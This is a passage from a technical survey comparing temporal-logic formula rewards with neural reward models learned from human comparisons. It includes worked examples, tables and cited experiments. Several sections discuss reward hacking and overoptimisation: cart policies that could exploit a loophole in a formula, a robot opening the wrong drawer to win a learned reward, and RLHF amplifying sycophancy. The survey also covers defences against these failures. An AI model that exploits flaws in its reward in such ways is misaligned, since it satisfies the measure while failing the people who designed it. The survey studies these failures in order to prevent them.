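The nearest documented case of a policy falling short of its designers' intent comes from a different version of the cart task. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026), the cart's task was to visit region A on the left, then move to region B on the right and stay there. The reward machine gave 1 point per step at first, 2 after the visit to A and 10 in B. Some policies stayed on the left and collected about 800 points, while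 successful ones earned about 3,000. The researchers call this a local optimum, a solution that small changes don't improve. The reward ranked the intended behaviour higher, so this isn't reward hacking in the strict sense.

They then added an STL formula that ends the attempt if the cart stays left of the centre for 300 consecutive steps, starting at some point between steps 100 and 200. In all ten training runs with this formula, the policies reached about 3,000 points. The new formula can still be exploited. Every such 300-step period includes steps 200 to 400, so a cart that crosses the centre once during those steps can return to the left and keep collecting 2 points per step. None of the ten runs produced a policy that did this, probably because a cart that has crossed the centre is already close to B and its much larger reward.

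None of these three studies measured how often a policy satisfied its formula while failing to do what people wanted. They mainly report satisfaction, robustness or reward, none of which falls when a policy exploits a loophole. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues came closest in a highway task, where they evaluated the driving with longer formulas that were not used in the reward. This could reveal where the reward differed from the longer formulas, but not a requirement missing from both.

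### Defences for neural rewards

A common defence is a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It limited the damage but didn't improve the true score at a given distance from the starting point. It didn't help much with the drawers either, where gentler optimisation only slowed the growth of wrong-drawer failures.

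Another defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores cautiously, for example by taking the lowest, which is the same operation as "and" in a temporal logic formula. If one network overrates a trajectory, another may not, and taking the lowest score then removes the incentive to exploit the error. But networks trained on the same comparisons can share an error. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or other cautious scores reduced overoptimisation. The title of one states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

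New human comparisons can correct the reward model's errors as the policy starts to exploit them. They helped in Pong, but not in the preliminary test by Tien and colleagues. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes using the policy's internal activity to update the reward model, so that it stops giving inflated scores to the same patterns.

Luo and colleagues also propose a check before training starts. They run the initial policy, label the outcomes and score the trajectories with the reward. If an unwanted outcome scores above the trajectories it could replace, training will probably make it more common. The check needed 120 to 512 trajectories, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Its predictions were right in all nine studies, and in seven the researchers made the prediction before training. The check requires someone to name the unwanted outcome in advance.

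Their fix produces the re-rendered frames in the drawer table. After each attempt, the program moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its original place in the simulator, renders the frames again and has Robometer score those. Opening the upper drawer then earns no reward. Like a predicate, this fix requires someone to specify which objects matter, and it also needs a simulator during training.

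### Defences for formulas

A designer can close a known loophole in a formula by adding a clause, and can often prove that the behaviour that exploited it now violates the formula. Training a neural reward model on new comparisons usually gives no such proof. But each added clause can have its own loopholes, as the cart's 300-step rule shows, and it makes the formula harder to read.

Finding the loopholes is the harder part. A program could search for high-scoring trajectories that satisfy the formula and show them to a person, much as Roy and Huang's method looks for revealing examples. This would probably expose the robot in the basement quickly. It would miss the drip stand if the simulator didn't include one, and a person who saw only the scale's reading would accept the robot that presses on the shelf. The check by Luo and colleagues should also work for formulas, because it needs only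 scores and labelled outcomes, but they tested it on neural rewards.

Verification can prove that a trained policy obeys the formula, but it doesn't rule out exploitation, because a policy that exploits a loophole in the formula also obeys it. Jothimurugan and colleagues list several verification methods, including computing every state the policy can reach and adding a barrier that blocks violations while the policy runs.

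On the evidence so far, it is harder to exploit a formula than a neural reward by breaking a rule that the formula states and measures correctly. This follows from a proof, within the limits described above. The claim that formulas are harder to exploit overall is only an argument, because experiments have measured overoptimisation for neural rewards, but the training studies on STL rewards didn't look for loopholes. A fair test would fit both rewards to the same comparisons, train a policy on each, and judge the behaviour with a measure that neither reward uses. Luo and colleagues used the simulator's record of the drawers as such a measure.

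## What goes wrong when the formula cannot express the preference?

Suppose two margins, x and y, describe each trajectory, and a person wants x + y to be large. The template is "x is at least 0 and y is at least 0". The person compares three trajectories, A, B and C, which all satisfy the template, and prefers both A and C to B.

| Trajectory | x | y | Sum | Template, equal weights | Two copies joined by "or" |
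|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 8 |

The template's score is min(w₁x, w₂y). Only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking, so we can fix w₁ at 1. If w₂ is at most 1, A scores w₂ and B scores 3w₂, so B wins. If w₂ is above 1, B scores 3, and A beats it only when w₂ is above 3. By the same reasoning, C beats B only when w₂ is below 1/3. No value of w₂ meets both conditions, so every choice of weights gets at least one of the two answers wrong.

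More comparisons can't help, because a formula that joins predicates with "and" scores each trajectory by its smallest margin. A trajectory therefore can't come last if, for every predicate, some other trajectory has a smaller margin. C has less x than B, and A has less y than B, so at least one of them always scores below B.

A reward that adds the two margins fits both answers. Two copies of the formula joined by "or" also fit both, if each copy has its own weights. For example, the first copy, with weights of 1 and 8, gives A a score of 8, and the second, with weights of 8 and 1, gives C a score of 8. Neither copy gives B more than 3. The "or" takes the larger value for each trajectory, so A and C both score higher than B.

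The two-copy formula accepts exactly the same trajectories as the original, so violations are still guaranteed to score below zero. The sum does not guarantee this. A trajectory with margins of 20 and −1 breaks the rule and scores −1 under the two-copy formula, but its sum is 19, which is higher than A's.

However, the two-copy formula hasn't learned the sum. A trajectory with margins of 5 and 5 has a sum of 10 and should beat A, but it scores only 5. One more comparison would correct this, since with weights of 1 and 4 in one copy and 4 and 1 in the other, the new trajectory scores 5, A and C score 4, and B scores 3. On a graph of the two margins, points with equal sums form a straight line, while points with equal scores under the formula form a staircase. Each extra copy can add a step and bring the staircase closer to the line, but it also adds weights to learn.

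### Which rankings can a template produce?

Karagulle and colleagues' 2026 paper on rankings gives an example in which the formula "x and y" isn't rank-realizable, meaning that its weights can't produce every possible order of the trajectories. The four trajectories, E, F, G and H, have margins of (8, 0.125), (2, 0.5), (0.5, 2) and (0.125, 8). They are the same four used earlier to show how different weights can produce the same ranking.

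| Weight on y, with the weight on x at 1 | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| above 16 | E, F, G, H |
| 4 to 16 | F, E, G, H |
| 1 to 4 | F, G, E, H |
| 1/4 to 1 | G, F, H, E |
| 1/16 to 1/4 | G, H, F, E |
| below 1/16 | H, G, F, E |

Karagulle and colleagues list seven of the 24 possible rankings as achievable. Working through the weights gives only six, because F and G swap places at the same weight at which E and H do. Either way, the template can't produce most of the rankings, including all those that put F or G last.

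As the set of trajectories grows, the formula can express a smaller share of the possible rankings. Each pair of trajectories swaps places at most once as the weight on y rises, so n trajectories can have at most n(n − 1)/2 + 1 rankings. For ten trajectories, that is 46 of the more than 3.6 million possible rankings.

Joining two copies with "or" makes all 24 rankings of E, F, G and H possible. The next table shows why, using weights of 0.5 on x and 8 on y in the first copy, and swapping them in the second.

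| Trajectory | First copy | Second copy | Score | Weight that sets the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 0.06 | 1 | y in the first copy |
| F | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | x in the first copy |
| G | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | y in the second copy |
| H | 0.06 | 1 | 1 | x in the second copy |

All four trajectories have a score of 1, but each score depends on a different weight. Increasing the y weight in the first copy from 8 to 8.8 raises E's score to 1.1 and leaves the others at 1. Small changes to the four weights can therefore put the trajectories in any order.

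Karagulle and colleagues turn this idea into a general test. A mixed-integer program searches for weights that give every trajectory in a set a score of 1, with a different predicate and moment determining each score. If it finds them, the template is rank-realizable for that set.

Joining the copies with "and" doesn't help here. If one copy has weights a and b and the other has weights c and d, the score is the smallest of ax, by, cx and dy. A single copy with weights min(a, c) and min(b, d) gives the same score.

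Which kind of copy helps depends on the formula. For "x or y is at least 0", the test could certify a rank-capacity of 2, meaning the formula can put some set of two trajectories in any order. Adding a copy with "or" left this at 2, but adding one with "and" raised it to 4. For "always, x or y is at least 0", either kind of copy doubled the certified capacity. Karagulle and colleagues don't yet have a general rule for predicting these gains.

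They also tested the earlier robot navigation task, which has a choice of two regions and a forbidden square. They generated twelve successful trajectories using random weights, but the program couldn't certify that the template can produce every ranking of them. Several of the trajectories were nearly identical, which makes it hard to move one far up the ranking without moving the others.

Failing the test doesn't prove that some ranking is impossible, because the certificate is sufficient but not necessary for a template to be rank-realizable. A complete check would have to try all 479,001,600 rankings of the twelve trajectories.

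When the program could choose the trajectories itself, it found 45 that the same template can rank in any order. This was the largest number Karagulle and colleagues tried that the program could solve within an hour, so the template's true capacity may be higher. But the program didn't have to respect the robot's dynamics, and a real robot may be unable to produce such varied trajectories.

A template can be useful without being rank-realizable, since people are unlikely to hold most of the possible rankings. Few people would rank one of two nearly identical trajectories first and the other last. The rankings a template cannot express matter when they include reasonable preferences, such as a preference for a large sum.

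### Preferences that no weights can produce

Some preferences cannot be expressed however many copies the template contains, because trajectories that satisfy the formula always rank above those that violate it. If six of ten trajectories satisfy the formula and four violate it, at most 6! × 4! = 17,280 rankings are possible, less than 0.5% of all the ways to rank ten trajectories.

In their 2024 paper, Karagulle and colleagues deliberately use a formula that cannot express a driver's preference for a rolling stop. If a driver prefers this illegal option in five of 50 pairs, training accuracy can't exceed 90%. Every setting of the weights gets those five pairs wrong, so they don't affect which weights are chosen. They would under a Bradley-Terry loss, because shrinking all the scores reduces the loss from the five errors, though it also makes the predictions for the other 45 pairs less confident.

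The weights also can't order trajectories whose robustness is exactly zero. The artificial signal for a stationary car solved this problem but created a tie elsewhere. Every car that fails to stop now scores minus infinity, so a car that creeps past the sign scores the same as one that speeds through it. This matters only when the planner can't find a lawful trajectory, because it then can't use the formula to choose the less dangerous violation.

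Third, a template may be unable to express a preference for a moderate value. A passenger may like the car to keep about one metre from parked vehicles, neither much less nor much more. If the template only requires the car to always keep at least 0.5 metres away, no weights can make a distance of three metres score lower than one metre.

Adding an upper limit of three metres solves this. For a constant distance d, the score is the smaller of w₁(d − 0.5) and w₂(3 − d). The score is highest at 1.75 metres when the weights are equal, and at one metre when w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 1. Comparisons can then determine the preferred distance, but only because someone thought to add the upper limit. However, any car that keeps more than three metres away now violates the rule.

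### A missing condition in the Formula 1 study

In the Formula 1 study, Karagulle and colleagues removed one condition from a template to see how much the fit depended on it. The full formula joined these five conditions with "and":

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Progress | eventually, the completed share of the race is at least 0 |
| Starting position | 20th or better at the start |
| Car in front | always at most 30 seconds per lap slower than the car in front |
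| Lap time | always at most 150 seconds |
| Pit stops | every stop lasts at most 30 seconds |

The conditions on lap time and the car in front don't apply while the safety car or yellow flags slow the race. The researchers corrected lap times for pit stops and the weight of the fuel, which falls during the race. They left the 2023 race out of the training data because a false start had shortened it from 53 laps to 51.

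The limits are loose, so the formula works mainly as a score rather than a rule. A car that starts 20th meets the position limit with a margin of zero, so as the formula is written, its total score can't be above zero. No weights could rank it above a car with a positive score, even if it overtook half the field.

The table shows the percentage of pairs that each method ordered correctly, with and without the lap-time condition. Random sampling results are averages over 1,000 repetitions.

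| Cars and formula | Random sampling, training | Random sampling, 2025 race | Mixed-integer program, training | Mixed-integer program, 2025 race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishers only, all five conditions | 86.7 | 82.5 | 92.9 | 81.7 |
| Finishers only, no lap times | 86.7 | 82.5 | 93.9 | 81.7 |
| All cars, all five conditions | 81.2 | 78.8 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| All cars, no lap times | 81.3 | 78.9 | 90.2 | 64.7 |

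When the data included cars that retired or never started, removing lap times improved the program's fit but made its predictions much worse. For the 2025 race, the drop would be from 162 correct pairs to 123, assuming 190 pairs in total. The researchers had judged from the weights that lap times were the most important condition for this data. For finishers only, they ranked starting position first, and removing lap times made almost no difference.

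The missing condition doesn't fully explain the fall, because random sampling did equally well without it. The program's weights fitted the past races more closely, including the retirements, but transferred worse to the new race. Karagulle and colleagues call this overfitting and suggest a stronger penalty on large weights or a more representative formula. But the fall was observed in one solver run on one test race. Random sampling had a standard deviation of ten points on the same test, so some of its runs probably did about as badly.

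The rise in training accuracy is also misleading. If every car meets the lap-time limit, the full formula can match the shorter one by giving lap times a weight so large that they never determine the score. Its best possible fit is therefore at least as good, so the shorter formula's five-point lead must come from the solver's four-hour time limit or the penalty on large weights, not from a better description of racing.

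### Learning the structure

Copies and extra conditions help only if somebody knows the template needs them. A program that also learns the structure could find the missing distinction itself. Rahmani and Fu's preference automata do this for sequences of events.

Preferences can also leave two outcomes unranked. The garden owner, for example, can't compare "only tulips" with "two kinds of flower, starting with daisies or orchids". Equal scores would mean that the owner finds these outcomes equally good, even though the owner can't compare them. Suppose the bee does only the tulips but finishes sooner. The owner prefers this to the slower version but still can't compare it with the two-flower outcome. If the two original outcomes had equal scores, the faster version would have to score higher than the two-flower one.

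To learn such an automaton, a person labels each pair of sequences as better and worse, equally good, or incomparable. The program then works in four steps:

1. It groups sequences that the person called equally good, including those connected only through a chain of such answers.
2. It orders the groups using the answers in which one sequence was better.
3. It builds a tree of states in which each sequence follows its own path from the start, sharing only the beginnings that sequences have in common.
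4. It tries to merge states, rejecting any merger that would make sequences from different groups end in the same state.

The first step could group sequences wrongly when the preferences come from real people. Someone may see no difference between a robot that takes 60 seconds and one that takes 61, or between 61 and 62, and so on up to 120. The program would then put all these sequences in one group, even though the person clearly prefers 60 seconds to 120.

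This learning problem is NP-hard because an older NP-hard problem can be converted into it. The older problem is to find the smallest automaton that accepts every sequence on one list and rejects every sequence on another. To convert it into comparisons, one ranks every sequence on the first list above every sequence on the second and treats sequences on the same list as equally good. An automaton with at most k states fits these comparisons if and only if one with at most k states solves the older problem.

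In practice, the number of comparisons was a bigger obstacle than computing time. Rahmani and Fu generated random sequences of flowers and had a program compare them according to the owner's true preferences. The table shows how many of ten samples led to the correct automaton.

| Sequences in the sample | Each compared with a third of the others | Each compared with half of the others |
|---|---|---|
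| 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 |
| 200 | 6 | 9 |
| 400 | 4 | 10 |
| 700 | 9 | 10 |

Even the largest samples took about 40 seconds to process. But comparing each of 200 sequences with half of the others requires at least 10,000 comparisons, while the driving formula used 35 comparisons per person. Rahmani and Fu chose their pairs at random and leave choosing more informative ones to future work.

An automaton with k states can also distinguish only k kinds of history, so it can't check whether a robot has made as many deliveries as pickups if the numbers can grow without limit. If there are at most ten of each, it needs 21 states to track the difference. Because an automaton reads events instead of measurements, it gives two trajectories with the same events the same rank, even if one passes much closer to a wall. Weighted STL can rank them by their margins.

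### Wrong assumptions in a neural reward model

A neural reward model can rank A and C above B. But it can be misspecified in a different way, because it assumes that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give an example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, where every step has a reward of −1 until the robot reaches a goal. In one clip the robot takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other two steps away. Both clips have a sum of −2, so the standard model predicts that people choose each clip half the time.

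Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how far a clip departs from the best possible behaviour. If V is the highest total reward still obtainable from a state, then in a task without chance:

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end))

Suppose the robot starts four steps from the goal, so V(start) is −4. After two steps towards it, V(end) is −2 and the regret is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0. After two steps away, V(end) is −6 and the regret is 4. With a regret difference of 4, the logistic curve predicts that people choose the clip of the robot moving towards the goal about 98% of the time.

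The two assumptions can also predict opposite preferences. In another example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall and ends just before the crash, while a second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The standard model predicts a preference for the first clip, because the scrape lowers the reward and the crash hasn't happened yet. In tasks that involve chance, regret measures the quality of the decision instead of the outcome, so buying a lottery ticket isn't a good choice just because the ticket wins.

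To see which assumption describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught participants to drive a delivery van around a grid, with rewards shown as amounts of money. They collected 1,812 usable preferences from 50 people. On answers not used for fitting, the average cross-entropy was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically gave the clip that the person chose a probability of 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward and 50% for guessing. Regret is the better model, but neither predicts individual answers well.

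The wrong assumption did little harm with about 180 answers or more, when policies trained under either assumption were close to optimal. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often. The researchers had collected some of the answers only to help the summed model. Without them, its policies were worse than random behaviour.

Regret is hard to compute because V depends on the reward that the program is still learning. Knox and colleagues avoid solving the task again at every update by estimating V from a set of policies prepared beforehand. They tested this on small grids and left deep networks to later work. The regret model also assumes that people recognise the best behaviour, which is less likely when they know little about the task. A follow-up, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), presents ways to bring people's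 answers into line with the model instead of fitting the model to people, such as training people or changing the question.

In tasks without randomness, regret and summed reward make the same predictions if both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task. The problem is therefore most serious for short clips like those Christiano and colleagues used. Participants in the driving studies saw whole manoeuvres, which makes this error much less likely.

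Even when the assumption about sums is correct, the comparisons may not determine the right behaviour. In one of the proofs by Knox and colleagues, a safe action gives 0, while a risky action gives 11 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is slightly better on average. If people always choose the higher outcome, they rank 11 above 0 and 0 above −10. A learned reward that replaces the 11 with 9 fits every answer but makes the safe action better on average. Answers with some randomness could reveal the size of the gaps between outcomes, but the WSTL objective counts only the order of pairs, so it couldn't use that information.

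A constant error in the learned reward has a similar effect. If the true reward is −1 per step until the robot reaches the goal and the learned reward is +1, both predict the same choices between clips of equal length. But a robot trained on the learned reward avoids the goal to keep collecting reward.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) presents a general theory that separates the two kinds of problem. In the first, several rewards fit the data equally well, as with the 9 and the 11. In the second, the program has a wrong model of how people's behaviour depends on their preferences, as when it assumes that people judge by sums but they judge by regret. The theory covers learning from demonstrated behaviour rather than comparisons, and gives exact conditions under which a wrong model still leads to a correct reward. Skalse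 and Abate consider it unrealistic to remove all misspecification, so they consider it important to know whether a small error in the model causes a small or a large error in the reward. Learning the model of behaviour together with the reward does not easily solve the problem, because it always allows some degenerate solutions, as shown by earlier impossibility theorems by Armstrong and Mindermann that they cite.

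*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four responses, a, b, c and d. People prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time, and c to b 64% of the time, so any scoring function must get at least one of these pairs wrong. People favour a and b over c and d when the log-odds of their choices between the two groups are averaged, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward gives c and d the higher average score. How serious this is depends on the measure, because the 98% pair dominates the log-odds. If choices are instead counted by share, weighted by how often each pair occurs, a and b win only 48% of the time.

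### Which failures does training accuracy reveal?

Low training accuracy is a warning, but it doesn't show the cause. In the stop-sign scenario, the driving formula ordered 81% of the training pairs correctly. The errors could come from inconsistent answers, a template that can't express the preference, or a search that missed the best weights. Asking the same questions twice measures inconsistency, and a solver that proves its result optimal rules out a failed search. Fitting a more flexible model to the same answers helps to test the template. The linear Bradley-Terry model reached only 83% on these pairs, so there is little reason to think the template is the problem.

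This warning appears less often with a neural network, because a network can fit almost any set of answers. A template with many weights can have the same problem. The table below lists this section's failures and ways to detect them.

| Failure | Training accuracy | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The person ranks a balanced trajectory such as B last | falls | a more flexible model that fits the same answers |
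| Satisfying trajectories tie at zero | falls | a check for equal scores |
| The person prefers to break the rule | falls only if the pairs include violations | comparisons of violating with satisfying trajectories |
| The template lacks a condition | can fall, stay the same or rise | data from new conditions |
| The reward per step is off by a constant | stays the same | clips of different lengths, or the trained policy's behaviour |
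| The reward has the right order but the wrong gaps | stays the same | comparisons of risky and safe actions instead of outcomes |

The driving study couldn't have detected a preference for breaking the rule, because participants compared only lawful trajectories.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes hidden failures using a learned reward of αq + (1 − α)s, where q is how acceptable an output really is, s is a feature that people's answers happened to reward, and α is between 0 and 1. If q and s are always equal in the training data, the reward orders every training pair correctly. But if α is 0.5, a new output with q = 0.2 and s = 1 scores 0.6, while one with q = 0.8 and s = 0 scores 0.4. Optimising the reward then favours the worse output, although nothing in the training data showed a problem.

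When a missing condition does affect the fit, a program can learn less from the answers. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) tests this with a robot arm that carries a coffee mug. The robot could learn only how much its distance from the table matters. When a person pushed the arm down towards the table, it learned the right weight. When the person turned the mug upright, a standard learner treated this as information about the table, learned meaningless weights and began to oscillate. The improved version also estimated how well distance from the table explained each correction. Distance explained the mug correction poorly, so this version changed its weights much less.

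A formula learner could run a similar check by estimating the scale of the scores from the answers. The online driving method set this scale by hand. If even the best weights predict choices only slightly better than chance, the estimated scale will be small. This would make the program less likely to rely on those weights, but somebody would still have to work out which condition is missing.

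## Can a formula and a network be combined?

A network can learn preferences that no choice of weights in a formula template can express, and a formula can keep every violation at the bottom of the ranking. Researchers have tried to get both benefits by using a formula to set limits and a network to rank what remains, by using networks to supply the formula's predicates, and by using an automaton to generate the comparisons. Few of these experiments used human comparisons. The driving study comes closest to a combination learned from them, but its models were simpler than a deep network. Most of the others learned from a task's own rewards or from a program's judgements.

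### A formula for the limits, a network for the rest

The simplest combination uses the formula only to decide whether a trajectory is acceptable. Let N(A) be the score that a neural reward model gives to trajectory A, after training on people's comparisons of acceptable trajectories. The combined score is:

score(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−N(A))) if A satisfies the formula

score(A) = robustness of A if A violates it

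The first line always gives a number between 0 and 1, and the second always gives 0 or less. Every satisfying trajectory therefore ranks above every violating one, whatever the network has learned. The logistic curve rises with N, so the rule preserves the network's ranking of satisfying trajectories. The table applies the rule to the earlier trajectories P, Q and R, with invented network scores.

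| Trajectory | Robustness | Network score N | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Q | 0.4 | 2 | 0.88 |
| R | −0.1 | 5 | −0.10 |

R has the highest network score but still comes last, because it cuts through the forbidden zone.

This combination removes the template's limits on ranking trajectories that satisfy the formula, so it allows rankings that Karagulle and colleagues showed some templates cannot produce. It also removes the ties at the stop sign, because the network can rank the cars that stop properly. It does not help a driver who prefers a rolling stop, because the formula still ranks it below every lawful stop.

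The network still has its usual weaknesses when it ranks behaviours within the formula's limits. It may need more comparisons than a template does, its ranking is hard to interpret, and it can be wrong about unfamiliar behaviour. For example, a robot arm that spins at high speed without touching anyone satisfies "always keep clear of people", and the network could give it the highest score.

The driving study's figures show how this would work with the linear Bradley-Terry model in place of a network. Adding the formula wouldn't change the model's accuracy on lawful pairs, but it would raise the model's safety test result from 40% to 100%. The weighted formula would then lose its large lead in that test and be ahead only on lawful pairs, by one to three points.

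As with robustness, the guarantee covers single trajectories but not averages, so a policy that sometimes breaks the rule can still have the higher average score. Giving every violation a fixed score of −M limits how much more often such a policy can break the rule. The network's part of the average score always differs by less than 1 between two policies, so a policy whose violation rate is higher by at least 1/M always has the lower average. If M is 1,000, that is a difference of 0.1 percentage points. With a smaller difference, the policy that breaks the rule more often may still have the higher average.

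A lexicographic objective closes this gap by first maximising the probability of satisfying the formula and using the network's score only to break ties. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) derives such objectives from axioms about rational choice, and notes that even the tiniest gain on the first priority outweighs any gain on the second. A car that obeys the rule in 99.91% of runs would rank above one that obeys it in 99.90%, however unpleasant its driving. Reliably detecting that difference would take about 750,000 simulated runs of each car.

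Priorities can also be learned from people's choices. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) presents a method that learns several reward functions and ranks alternatives by the first, then the second, and so on. Nobody has to write a formula, but then nothing guarantees that the first reward matches the safety rule.

Ranking violations last doesn't prevent a policy from committing them. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts two ways to enforce a rule. A shield uses a verified policy or a simplified model of the environment to check each action as the policy runs and block unsafe ones, so its protection depends on the accuracy of its model. The other method turns violations into costs during training, which gives the policy frequent feedback, but the trained policy can still break the rule.

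### Networks that supply the predicates

A formula for a robot with a camera needs predicates that nobody can define in pixels. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, tackle this by training a network to recognise what the predicates refer to. In one of their examples, a robot in a grid must visit a pickaxe, lava and a door in any order. The program knows this task as an automaton but doesn't know what any of the objects look like. It learns in four steps:

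1. A network takes the current image and returns a probability for each symbol, such as "pickaxe" or "empty cell".
2. The program works out where the automaton would move for each symbol and averages the results using those probabilities. This gives a probability for each automaton state.
3. It uses these to predict the reward at that moment.
4. It compares its predictions with the rewards the robot actually received, and adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy. The automaton stays fixed.

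The policy receives the automaton's state probabilities along with the image, so it has an estimate of its progress.

The averaging step can produce the error that Li and colleagues found in robots digging for gold, because it treats repeated images of the same place as independent evidence. The error disappears only if the network's predictions for each image are nearly certain.

In *DeepDFA*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026) tested the method more widely. They compared it with a recurrent network that learned only from rewards and with a reward machine that received the correct symbols. All three used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, with ten runs per setting. The robot observed either its coordinates or an image of the grid, and some tasks had forbidden objects. The highest possible total reward was 100.

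When the reward rose with each step towards completing the automaton's task, the reward machine always reached the maximum and the new method came close, especially with coordinates. The recurrent network did worse and often settled on a poor policy early.

When the robot received a reward only for finishing and a penalty only for failing irreversibly, all three did worse. In tasks without forbidden objects, the reward machine reached about 70 to 80 and then declined. The new method stayed below that and did only slightly better than the recurrent network. In tasks with forbidden objects, the new method and the reward machine ended near zero because their policies avoided those objects but didn't complete the task. Correct symbols didn't help here, so part of the difficulty was exploration.

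A person's comparison of two whole trajectories is more like the second kind of reward. It doesn't show which moment decided the person's choice, so it may not be enough to teach a network what a pickaxe looks like. Neither paper tests this with human comparisons.

DeepDFA also includes a test on surveillance videos, where the program had to decide whether two people were meeting, moving together or doing neither. The automaton defined these events through simpler ones, such as walking or standing close together. The table shows F1 scores, which combine missed events and false alarms and have a maximum of 1. Each score is the average of ten runs at the learning rate that gave the best test result.

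| Model | Test score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDFA | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| NeSyA, another method that uses the automaton | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Transformer | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Recurrent network | 0.56 | 0.21 |

The automaton probably helped, but there were only eight training videos and three test videos. At the lowest learning rate, the transformer scored 0.78 and DeepDFA 0.73.

Learned predicates can also have the wrong meaning. If the task is to visit the pickaxe, lava and door in any order, a network that mistakes lava for doors and doors for lava still predicts every reward correctly. Reusing that network for "reach the door and always avoid lava" would send the robot into the lava. In the 2024 paper, Umili and colleagues counted how many ways of reassigning the five symbols would fit every possible sequence. For tasks without forbidden objects, 27 out of 3,125 fit on average, including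 the correct one, compared with six for tasks with forbidden objects. More data of the same kind can't eliminate the wrong ones, but a few labelled images of lava and doors could.

The method therefore removes the need to define objects by hand, but it brings the network's errors into the formula. A proof about the formula covers only what the network detects, so the loophole of false predicates remains.

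### An automaton that supplies the comparisons

In *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025), an automaton, rather than a person, compares the trajectories, and a reward model learns from those comparisons. Somebody still has to write the automaton and define the events it reads.

For each trajectory, the program counts the subgoals completed in the right order and measures the distance to the next one:

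score = w₁ × subgoals completed − w₂ × distance to the next subgoal

In one task, a character must collect a key, a sword from a chest and a shield before fighting a dragon. Suppose one trajectory completes two subgoals and ends one cell from the third, while another completes three and ends six cells from the dragon. If each completed subgoal adds 10 points and each remaining cell subtracts 1, they score 19 and 24, so the second ranks higher. If each cell subtracts 3 instead, they score 17 and 12, and the first ranks higher. The method uses only the order of the scores, and Alinejad and colleagues present it as a way to avoid setting reward values by hand, but someone still has to set these weights.

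The reward model then learns from the preferred and rejected trajectories. Its loss for each pair is:

max(0, m − (R(preferred) − R(rejected)))

When m is 1, a pair whose rewards differ by 0.4 in the right direction has a loss of 0.6, and one whose rewards differ by 1.5 has no loss. In Bradley-Terry training, by contrast, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The reward model also receives the automaton's current state, so it can distinguish a character that has the key from one that doesn't. The static version learns the reward once from random trajectories. The dynamic version repeatedly collects trajectories from the latest policy and updates the reward.

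The researchers tested both versions on six tasks: four small grid games, a vehicle that collects items on hilly terrain with limited energy, and a warehouse robot. The baselines were a hand-written reward, a simple reward for each correct automaton step, a reward machine, and a method that derives rewards from a temporal logic formula. The main measure was the reward earned per step of training. The dynamic version did best in two of the grid games, and both versions were competitive in the other two. Both beat all the baselines in the vehicle and warehouse tasks.

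The size of the advantage over the reward machine is hard to judge because the paper describes that baseline in two ways. The main text lists a reward of 1 point for each correct transition, but the appendix lists 5, with additional rewards and penalties.

The clearest results are for a second way of scoring trajectories, which uses values learned in a simpler version of the task. Across 200 trajectories in the dragon game, these scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward earned. In another test, a trained policy continued from the ends of 200 partial trajectories. It completed the task 94% of the time from those with above-median scores and 73% of the time from the others. The scores therefore track progress, but neither test shows that people would agree with them.

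Alinejad and colleagues also prove that the resulting policy is close to the best one under several assumptions, including that the learned reward is nearly correct on most trajectories in the training distribution. They then treat the reward as equally accurate on the trajectories that the trained policy produces, but a learned reward can fail on those trajectories, as the spinning robot arm showed.

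The method removes the limit on the number of comparisons, since a program can answer as many as needed. But the reward becomes a sum again, so an agent can offset a violation with reward earned elsewhere. The reward model also can't learn anything about people's wishes that the automaton leaves out.

Mixing the automaton's answers with human ones could address the last problem. In the driving study's safety test, which did this on a small scale with a formula instead of an automaton, the added pairs greatly improved both standard methods. A deep network might also learn the rule from such pairs, but this isn't guaranteed.

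### Preferences that people can name but not define

Some preferences are hard to write as predicates even with perfect sensors. A family may want a household robot to walk more softly at night, but few people could define softness in terms of joint angles. In *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022) propose learning such concepts from examples.

The robot's developers first rank clips by each attribute, such as softness or step size. A network learns to score each attribute using the Bradley-Terry model, with "this clip is softer" in place of "this clip is better". A second network learns a reward for any chosen combination of attribute strengths, using comparisons generated from the first network's scores. The user then watches the robot and asks for more or less of an attribute, and the program adjusts the target by binary search, repeatedly halving the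 range of possible values.

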